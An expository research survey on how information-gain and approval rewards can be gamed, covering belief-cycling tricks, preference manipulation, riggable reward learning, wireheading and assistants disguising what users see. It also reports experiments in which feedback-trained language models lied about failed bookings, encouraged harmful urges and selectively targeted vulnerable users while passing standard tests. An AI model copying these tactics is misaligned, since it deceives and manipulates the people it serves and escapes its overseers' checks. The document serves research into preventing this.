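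In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent must match a hidden switch that it can only infer from two visible ones. The switches follow a pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. The agent could overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then lose track of the hidden switch and score less. Accurate observation is useful to this agent only for matching the switch. In a perfectly predictable world, it would not need to keep looking once it had learned the pattern.

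Hibbard's repair works only if the agent has a good model of its environment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page on his website, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

### What a knowledge-seeking agent has to assume

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would still be vulnerable to a noisy television. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced this kind of agent, which needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. The agent measures success by how improbable its observations were under its beliefs. This measure works well if every possible world is deterministic, because an observation can then be surprising only when the agent is unsure which world it is in. In a random world, the agent can make its sequence of observations extremely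 improbable by watching coin tosses.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by switching to information gain. They show that the new agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. *AIXIjs* demonstrates both kinds of agent in a grid where one tile produces random observations. The agents that seek surprise stay at the tile and stop exploring, while the one that seeks information gain ignores the tile and explores the rest of the grid.

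The protection depends on the true world being among those the agent considers possible. *AIXIjs* calls this the only strong assumption of its setup. If an assistant believes people answer with 90% reliability, and has no hypothesis in which they answer at random, it will treat answers a user picked by coin toss as evidence about her tastes.

An agent must also know which observations it produced itself. Suppose the cooking assistant can edit the log of its conversation with the user, and adds the line "I like spicy food" in her name. If it remembers doing this, the line is equally likely whether she likes mild or spicy food, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief that she likes spicy food at 0.5. A separate classifier that reads the log and attributes the line to her moves to 0.9. If the classifier's belief determines the reward, the assistant earns 0.531 bits for a line it made up. Most practical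 systems resemble the second case, since a separate program often calculates the reward and lacks a full record of what the agent did.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change how its score is calculated. Ring and Orseau's box can alter everything the agent observes, including a reward that arrives as an observation, but it can't alter the rule that turns observations into a score. An agent that could directly enter a belief of 0.99, or a reward of 1,000 bits, would not need to invent observations.

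### Two identical options

Robots that learn preferences often show a person two possible movements and ask which she prefers. One popular rule for choosing the pair is to remove as much "volume" as possible from the robot's belief. After an answer, the robot multiplies the weight of each value of $\theta$ by the probability of that answer, and the volume removed is the total weight lost before it rescales. The expected loss is

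$$1 - \sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer})^2$$

where $P(\text{answer})$ is the robot's prediction before it asks.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a robot can get the highest possible score by offering the same movement twice. The person then chooses each option with probability 1/2 regardless of her preferences, so the score is 1 − (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2, the maximum for two options. Every value of $\theta$ loses half its weight, so when the robot rescales the weights, it returns to its original belief and has gained 0 bits. With ten identical options, the score rises to 0.9 and the gain is still 0.

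In the kitchen, the rule ranks questions like this:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two identical curries do you prefer? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mild or spicy? (even odds, 90% reliable answer) | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| Mild or spicy? (even odds, fully reliable answer) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mild or spicy? (already 90% sure, 90% reliable answer) | 0.295 | 0.211 |

The rule gives the first three questions the same score, and it ranks the question about the two identical curries above the last question, even though the last question would tell the cook something.

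Roboticists had used the rule successfully for years because, according to Bıyık and colleagues, their programs were not good enough at maximising it. The search usually stopped at a question that scored higher than similar questions but not the highest overall, and such questions tend to be more informative than the top-scoring one. A more powerful search could therefore have made the robots worse at learning.

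Even without identical options, the rule favours questions that people can barely answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether a person would prefer it to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Suppose the person is equally likely to like or dislike speed, and each metre per second changes their reward by one unit. Under the model of human choice that Bıyık and colleagues use, someone who likes speed would choose 5.1 only 55% of the time, and the robot would gain about 0.007 bits. If it asked about 2 or 8 metres per second instead, it would gain 0.975 bits, even though both questions remove the same volume.

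*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proposes choosing a robot's questions by information gain instead of volume removal. A question with identical options scores highest under volume removal but lowest under information gain, which is no harder to compute. The method also subtracts a penalty for each question and stops when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its expected information gain. In simulations and user studies, robots learned significantly faster with information gain than with volume removal, partly because people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

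The repair relies on the robot's model of how people choose. If the robot wrongly assumes that people can easily tell 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second, it will overestimate how much it would learn from that question and may still ask it.

### Moving a belief in circles

An agent can also earn reward by changing a belief and then changing it back. This can happen when the designer rewards each answer by the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one. If an answer moves the cook's belief in "spicy" from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is 0.531 bits. If the next answer returns it to 0.5, the reward is another 0.737 bits. The cook has then earned 1.268 bits and is as uncertain as it was at the start. Ten such cycles would earn 12.7 bits of reward on a question with only 1 bit to learn.

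An honest Bayesian agent can't plan to do this. Its present belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after the next answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If its belief is 0.9, the 82% chance of rising to 0.988 and the 18% chance of falling to 0.5 average out to 0.9. If its model of the user is correct, it will complete ten cycles in a row about once in 28 million attempts. The more likely outcomes bring much less reward, and its expected total over any number of questions cannot exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it began with.

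A wrong model makes the cycles more common. Suppose the cook holds a belief of 0.9 and assumes the user's answers are 90% reliable, but the user is answering by coin toss. A "mild" that contradicts the cook's belief then comes 50% of the time instead of the expected 18%. Measured by KL divergence, the next answer brings an average of 0.416 bits, nearly twice the 0.211 the cook expected. If the reward were the fall in entropy, it would average −0.079 bits.

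An assistant that controls what a flawed classifier reads can deliberately move the classifier's belief the right way, whereas coin tosses do so only occasionally. Suppose the classifier gives too much weight to recent messages and doesn't separate the assistant's words from the user's. Without the user revealing anything, the assistant can talk about chillies until the classifier assigns a 90% probability to the user liking spicy food, talk about yoghurt until that probability falls back to 50%, and then start again.

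The teacher in Wan and colleagues' lesson experiment would have earned nothing from this trick under the main bonuses, because their gains and losses cancel over a cycle. They cancel only if the agent loses reward when the score gets worse. A designer might set negative bonuses to zero to avoid punishing the agent for an honest question that happened to bring a confusing answer. The cook would then earn 0.531 bits for becoming more certain and lose nothing for becoming less certain, and it could repeat the cycle for as long as it could move the belief.

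Kong and colleagues give the model a bonus for replies that change its next action. In principle, this bonus has a similar weakness, because the model loses nothing if a later reply reverses the change. If a user gives her airport as "Leeds", then "York", then "Leeds" again, each reply can change the next search and earn a bonus. A model could encourage this by asking whether the user is sure about the airport, which would look like a specific and relevant question. Their experiments do not show a model doing this.

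The table lists each measure, the ways to game it, and the known fixes. Even a perfect measure of learning would not stop an agent from changing the person to make her easier to predict.

| What earns the reward | How to earn it without learning | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Watch noise, or ask for arbitrary answers | Reward a fall in error, or information gain about a limited unknown |
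| Improbable observations | Find a source of real randomness (a delusion box does not help) | Information gain about which world is the real one |
| Volume removed from the belief | Offer identical options | Information gain, which is 0 for identical options |
| KL divergence at each step | Push a flawed classifier's belief back and forth | Reward the change in a score, so that cycles cancel |
| Fall in entropy, with losses set to zero | Push the belief back and forth | Count the losses too |
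| Fall in entropy | Make a classifier confident of anything, true or false | Score the belief against the person's true preference, where someone knows it |
| Accuracy or certainty at every turn | Pad the conversation | Reward the rise instead of the level |
| Information gain under a wrong model of people | Ask questions whose answers the model takes too seriously | A better model of how people answer, with no general guarantee |

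## Changing people so that they are easier to predict

Suppose half the people in a town prefer A, half prefer B, and an AI system knows nothing else about them. Its uncertainty is 1 bit per person. If it persuades people until 90% prefer A, its uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits per person without it asking anyone a question. Asking everyone which they prefer would reduce its uncertainty by the same amount if people answered correctly 90% of the time. A reward for reducing entropy would be 0.531 bits per person in both cases.

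The campaign also destroys evidence of what people originally wanted. Suppose everyone who preferred A still does, and four in five of those who preferred B have switched. Before the campaign, a truthful answer to "A or B?" would have given the system 1 bit of information, telling it exactly what that person wanted. Afterwards, the answer provides only 0.108 bits about the person's original preference, because someone who says "A" is almost as likely to have started out preferring B as A.

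A designer therefore has to specify whose preferences the system should become certain about. Write $\theta_0$ for what a person wanted at the start, $\theta_t$ for what she wants now, and $h$ for everything the system has observed and done. Two possible rewards are

$$r_{\text{start}} = H(\theta_0) - H(\theta_0 \mid h), \qquad r_{\text{now}} = H(\theta_0) - H(\theta_t \mid h)$$

They are equal as long as nobody's preferences change. A third possibility is to reward each answer for what it reveals about current preferences, comparing the system's belief just before the answer with its belief just after. These are the totals per person, in bits, if answers are always truthful:

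| What the system does | Information about the start | Certainty about now | Sum over answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once and changes nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuades the town until 90% prefer A, and never asks | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Asks every week for ten weeks, and makes the preference random again between questions | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A system rewarded for being certain about people's current preferences has an incentive to make people alike. If it is rewarded for what it learns from each answer, it has an incentive to keep people changing their minds, so that they always have something new to reveal. It gains nothing extra by changing people only if it is rewarded for information about the preferences they started with.

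### Watching things or stopping them

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared similar rewards in simulated worlds without people. In one world, particles drifted around a room. The agent could see only a small area, but it could permanently stop any particle in view. An agent rewarded for information gain about the current state of the world found the particles and watched them without stopping them. An agent rewarded for keeping its beliefs stable found and stopped them, so that it would know where they were even when it looked away.

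In a shooting game, the information-gain agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view, because the monster's random movements were a steady source of information. The agents rewarded for stable or certain beliefs shot the monsters, though the one rewarded for certainty alone killed fewer. Another agent, rewarded for both information gain and predictability, tended to pin a bouncing box against a wall without freezing it. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect it left the box some room to move because a moving box still provided information.

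These experiments show that the incentive can produce this behaviour in practice, but they can't show that an assistant would treat its users the same way, because particles and monsters have no preferences. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for stable beliefs might trap or destroy living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to be a better way of avoiding uncertainty.

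### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster paid the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth does best by reporting her real beliefs, provided that her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that condition. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They give a formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, from which the expected payments, using logarithms to base 2, work out as follows:

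| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.469 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.971 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.469 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.364 |

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because announcing any of them makes the probability of a run match the forecast. Of the three, 60% gives the AI the smallest reward because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. The rewards for 10% and 90% are equal, so the AI has no incentive to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably fails. The forecast with the largest reward is about 97%, which exaggerates the risk and makes a run very likely.

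Changing the scoring rule helps a little. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation when there are two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, a rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Honest forecasts would not solve the problem anyway, because the AI could honestly forecast a 90% chance of a run and so cause one that an equally honest forecast of 10% would probably have prevented.

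The same incentive arises when an AI earns reward for predicting its user's choices. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites Stuart Russell's observation that a recommender system can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable.

### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent rewarded for satisfying people's preferences, but not for being certain about them, can still have a reason to tamper with those preferences, because some are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it.

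Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever career that parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Kind of learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
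| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

In the formal definitions, a learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ once the agent has a complete history $h$ of its actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from learning which environment $\mu$ the agent is in:

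$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The environment then determines the right reward function, and the agent can only discover it. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the history onwards. If the agent can shift this average by acting differently, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

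A Bayesian's expected new belief equals her old one. In an unriggable process, this rule also holds for the average reward function, whatever the agent does. The child with the predictable parents breaks this rule. Suppose the learning process gives each of the two careers a probability of 50% until the child asks. The child knows that asking the mother will raise "banker" to 100%. If a designer rewarded the fall in the entropy of these probabilities, the child would earn 1 bit for an answer it already knew.

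Keeping the average fixed isn't always enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if black wins when it plays white, and vice versa. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning.

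A riggable process can also lead an agent to act in a way that earns it less reward whichever reward function is right. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it expects 9 points as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. But it would have had more points by either standard if it had asked the father and become a banker anyway. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, while every riggable process leads to such sacrifices under some relabelling of its reward functions.

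### Pointless questions and deliberate ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a grid of twelve squares. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The father stood next to the starting square, and the mother stood two squares away on the other side. Until the agent asked a parent, the rewards for each career were weighted by half. They trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each case.

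They compared this ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. They took the mother's answer as correct when scoring both. The best policies have these values:

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always banker, father always doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
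| Both always doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds for each | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, even odds for each career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because banking becomes its official goal only once it hears the answer. In the second case, either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it asks neither and collects the money, which still counts for half. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the mother would have disagreed.

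The counterfactual repair works by making the goal depend on something that the agent's actions cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by doing so, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. In general, the designer chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines the right reward function by what the original process would have learned under it:

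$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer still has to choose the default. In the experiment, the counterfactual agent did well partly because the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and sent the default route to her. A default route to the father would have made him the authority. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They also say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because people often want to correct a system after seeing what it does.

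### An agent that chooses its evidence

An agent can also tamper with the evidence about people's preferences without changing the preferences themselves. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function, which measures how good each state of the world is. This approach, called value reinforcement learning, is meant to prevent wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task.

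Without further restrictions, the agent still wireheads. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is bad (utility −1) and a 1/3 chance that losing is good (utility 1). A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose the game and rig its reward sensor to read 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only the second possibility, so the agent concludes that losing is good and gives its plan a value of 1. It has produced evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy, and it could foresee this result before it made a move.

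Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, in every state that might follow, its prediction of the reward its sensor will show agrees with the prediction implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the agent is certain to see a reward of 1, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the restriction rules out the plan. Losing without rigging the sensor has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

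They prove that every permitted action leaves the expected new belief equal to the old one:

$$C(u) = \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the agent's belief that $u$ is the true utility function, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of seeing reward $r$ in state $s$. The agent can still learn. Deciding to open the fridge should not make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

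In a small test with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restriction allowed the other agent to choose only states with a working sensor.

The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the agent's two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensor works, and how to ensure this in general is an open question. More importantly for preference learning, the true utility function in this model never changes. The restriction can stop an agent from forging evidence about what a person wants, but the model doesn't cover agents that could change what she wants.

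### Assistants with rival users

When several people have assistants, one assistant may gain by interfering with what another can learn. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), a summary of work in progress, describes a hypothetical pandemic in which two people want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that makes vaccines and learns her preferences from what she says. One assistant can poison the other person so that she gives no feedback. Her own assistant then can't learn what she wants, which lets the first assistant influence which vaccines hers makes.

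As a remedy, Ward proposes a shared value prior, an assumption built into each assistant that everyone's preferences are similar. The first AI can then learn about its own user from what the other person says, so it has a reason to let her speak. It will interfere only if interfering is worth more than hearing what she would have said.

The protection weakens as the assistant learns. For the assistant choosing between tea and coffee, an answer was worth 0.4 at even odds and 0.2 when it was 70% sure. Suppose the other person's answer tells the assistant just as much about its own user, and silencing her is worth 0.3. The assistant would listen to her at even odds but silence her once it was 70% sure. Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the remedy is temporary at best and relies on an assumption that may be false. Ward accepted both points, and suggested that assistants might stay uncertain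 for longer if people are themselves unsure what they want, or if their preferences change.

Ward lists other weaknesses. Some manipulation is informative, since a person's response to a threat shows what she cares about. An assistant might also interrogate someone else's user to get as much information as possible. Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way and doesn't care which people behave in which way, a person's behaviour is no evidence of her preferences. Even if no manipulation has happened, an observer who can't rule it out may be unable to interpret what a person does.

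### What models learned from users' approval

Some of the clearest experimental evidence of manipulation comes from language models trained on approval, not on an information reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users. It learned the following behaviour in four kinds of conversation:

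- When users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, it encouraged them.
- When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

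Talking users out of a trip is the closest example of changing a preference to make it easier to satisfy. One reply was a question about whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The advice about harmful actions also changed what users chose, but the researchers had written those users to enjoy the harmful action and give higher ratings afterwards, which they admit is unrealistic. Encouraging an existing urge or agreeing with an existing opinion is closer to flattery than to persuasion.

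The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one experiment with the therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. Checking a random sample of its conversations could easily have missed this. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored no differently from the original.

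Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. With this filtering, though, the model in the booking conversations stopped lying about failed bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all, a subtler form of influence. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also behaved much worse after training on user feedback.

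The users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. The study therefore shows that models can learn to influence people's immediate choices for reward. It doesn't show a model changing someone's lasting tastes to make her more predictable later. The teacher in Wan and colleagues' experiment, which insisted on hands-on lessons, did have an information reward, but its students' preferences were fixed.

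Recommender systems interact with the same people for years, so they have more opportunity to change lasting preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training for long-term engagement gives recommenders a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They train a model on past user data to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people, but their experiments use simulated users.

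Real data are harder to interpret. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to examine whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences. Such a trend would not by itself show the cause. *Solutions to preference manipulation* points out that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, it is difficult to tell whether it has come to know them better, they have changed on their own, or it has trained them to behave in ways that earn it reward. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how a feedback loop can sustain itself when recommendations affect what people do, their behaviour affects what they prefer, and the system learns from both. Rewards for engagement, like rewards for approval, are not information rewards, so these systems are evidence about the same kind of incentive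 but not about information-seeking as an objective.

### Which influence is legitimate?

Any helpful conversation can change what someone wants. A person who asks a cooking assistant about chillies may come to enjoy food she used to avoid, and a good doctor may change what a patient wants for dinner. A ban on all influence would prohibit these changes, so designers need a standard for which changes are legitimate.

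*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to write down an objective that doesn't reward an AI for changing people in ways they don't want. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this now, and he rates the first step at −100. Once converted, he would rate each further exposure to conspiracy theories at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the total for converting him is positive by the third step.

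Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule would fail Derek, who longs to be a poet. An AI following it would push him into that life and keep him there, although he would hate it once he had it. The original preferences may also be bad. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these:

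| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI may convert Bob, because the new Bob is easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI may ignore everything earlier versions of the person wanted |
| The person's at the start | The AI may prevent growth, or pursue an ambition the person comes to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better preferences |
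| Every version's, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

All eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The right choice also can't always be identified from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story about Bob can be swapped for one with exactly the same numbers in which the influence looks desirable. Whether a person is being educated or indoctrinated may depend on facts that the reward function leaves out, such as whether anyone deceived them.

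The AI's own explanation is also a poor guide. When Williams and colleagues let their manipulative models reason before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. *Solutions to preference manipulation* looks instead to meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about what their preferences should be. These may help in a case like Bob's, but an AI that can change someone's preferences might be able to change their meta-preferences too.

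The lack of an agreed standard is a difficulty for an AI that teaches, advises or treats people, but it is a weaker reason to reward the AI for certainty about their current preferences. A teacher may be right to change what her students like, but she should not be paid more simply because they all end up liking the same thing. A designer can allow useful influence while ensuring that it earns no information reward.

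The counterfactual repair would reward the assistant for information about what a person would have wanted if the assistant had followed a fixed default, such as saying nothing. In the town, its campaign for A would then earn no information reward. But nobody can observe what the townspeople would have wanted without the campaign. The designer would have to estimate it from people who had not used the assistant, and there would be fewer of them as its use spread.

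## Gathering information at other people's expense

An AI can harm a person while learning something true about her, even if it leaves her preferences unchanged. Suppose the cooking assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that its user has a nut allergy. As in the drinks example, asking her would yield an expected 0.115 bits. Putting nuts in her dinner and watching what happens would show for certain whether she has the allergy, and would yield 0.286 bits. A reward for information gain alone would therefore be about two and a half times as large for feeding her nuts as for asking her.

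The formula for information gain has no term for harm to the user, so the designer has to add one:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{info}} - \sum_i c_i(a)$$

Here $c_i(a)$ is the expected harm that action $a$ does to person $i$, in the same units as the task reward, and the sum includes everyone the action affects. Suppose an allergic reaction counts as a harm of 20, serving nuts has an expected harm of 1, and asking a question counts as a harm of 0.1 because it takes the user's time. If no task reward is at stake, the assistant asks when the weight on information, $w$, is between about 0.9 and 5.3, and serves the nuts when $w$ is higher. The harm term keeps the assistant from serving her nuts only if it is large enough relative to the weight on information.

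An assistance game needs no separate penalty for harming the user, because the assistant shares her reward. But the assistant counts harm to other people only as far as the user cares about it.

### Testing another driver

Self-driving cars have to deal with people who are not their users. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, gave a simulated car an information reward for finding out whether a nearby human driver was attentive or distracted. The two kinds of driver can look much the same until something happens on the road, so the car makes something happen. Its reward at each step is

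$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $b_t$ is its belief about the driver, $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers its ordinary aims, such as avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers chose by experiment. The car predicts how each kind of driver would respond to a short sequence of its own moves, then picks the sequence with the best expected total. To make these predictions, the researchers learned a reward function from people's driving in a simulator. They then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

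Nobody programmed the resulting manoeuvres by hand:

- On a highway, the car nudged into the lane of the driver beside it.
- With a driver behind it, the car braked.
- At an intersection, it inched forward to see whether the other driver would slow down.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then played the other driver, using a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both while paying attention and while playing a game on a phone, and encountered both a car that probed and a car that only watched. The probing car identified the driver's state more accurately, whether the driver was attentive or distracted. Averaged over the two cars, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. In the simulations without people, the car that only watched sometimes mistook one kind of driver for the other.

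Because of the collision term, the car returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection when the driver was distracted. But the term covers only crashes, not fright or annoyance, and Sadigh and colleagues had not tested whether drivers would accept being probed. They also warn that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change what the car was trying to measure.

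Probing other drivers may be worth some risk. People do it when they edge into a lane to see who will let them in, and a car that knows a driver is distracted can keep away from her. But the risk is greatest for the distracted driver, and the car can't know that she is distracted until it has moved towards her. A simulator study of eight young people cannot show how often such probing would end in a crash on a real road.

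Researchers are still developing the idea. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) describes a method that chooses a car's moves during lane changes to gain as much information as possible about another driver's preferences. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) considers a merge in which the other driver may be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Its planner probes only within a limit on conditional value at risk, roughly the average of the worst outcomes. Such a limit handles rare disasters better than an average over all outcomes does, but both depend on which harms the designers included in the model.

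### Hiding things from the user

Even an assistant that takes every harm to its user into account may have reason to mislead her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a human and an assistant share a reward but each sees only part of the world. They asked whether the best assistant would ever reduce what the human can see.

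By their definition, an action $\hat a$ interferes with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action $a$ with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but with a more informative signal for the human. Let $O_a(\cdot \mid s)$ be the probabilities of what she sees after action $a$ when the world is in state $s$. The signal from $a$ is more informative if some random scrambling rule $F$, which does not depend on the state, turns it into the signal from $\hat a$,

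$$F\big(O_a(\cdot \mid s)\big) = O_{\hat a}(\cdot \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s,$$

and no rule can turn it back. An assistant that blanks out a column of a price list interferes. One that misses a chance to speak because it is putting out a fire does not, since speaking would have left the fire burning.

In their example, a user is choosing between two machines in a computer cluster. Some machines are built for graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about the type of processor and a little about the CPU's maker, but the assistant knows neither preference. Today both options are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel. Later the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

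If she sees the machines as they are, she picks her favourite maker, and the assistant learns nothing about the choice it will face later. But the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine. She then chooses by type and reveals the preference that matters, though she may end up with the wrong maker. In the payoffs that Emmons and colleagues use, her favourite maker is worth 1 today and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If both preferences are equally likely to go either way and are unrelated, the expected payoffs are:

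| | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the real machines and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real machines and uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She tells the assistant what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the first two rows, her choice reveals exactly 1 bit about her preferences, so an agent rewarded for bits about any of her preferences would have no reason to prefer the disguise. The assistant uses the disguise because knowing about GPUs is worth far more to her than knowing about AMD and Intel. An agent that seeks information only as a means can therefore use a trick that an information reward would not encourage.

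The trick can work even on a user who knows about it. If the display shows her a GPU machine and a CPU machine, it may be accurate, so her best choice is still the type she prefers.

The disguise loses its advantage if she plays the game optimally. She could choose the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", even though both are CPU machines. The assistant would then learn what it needs from her choice without hiding the real machines. But she would have to ignore her taste in processors, and she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible for real people. They prove that in this game every best joint plan involves either interference or a user who doesn't simply pick what she likes best at the time.

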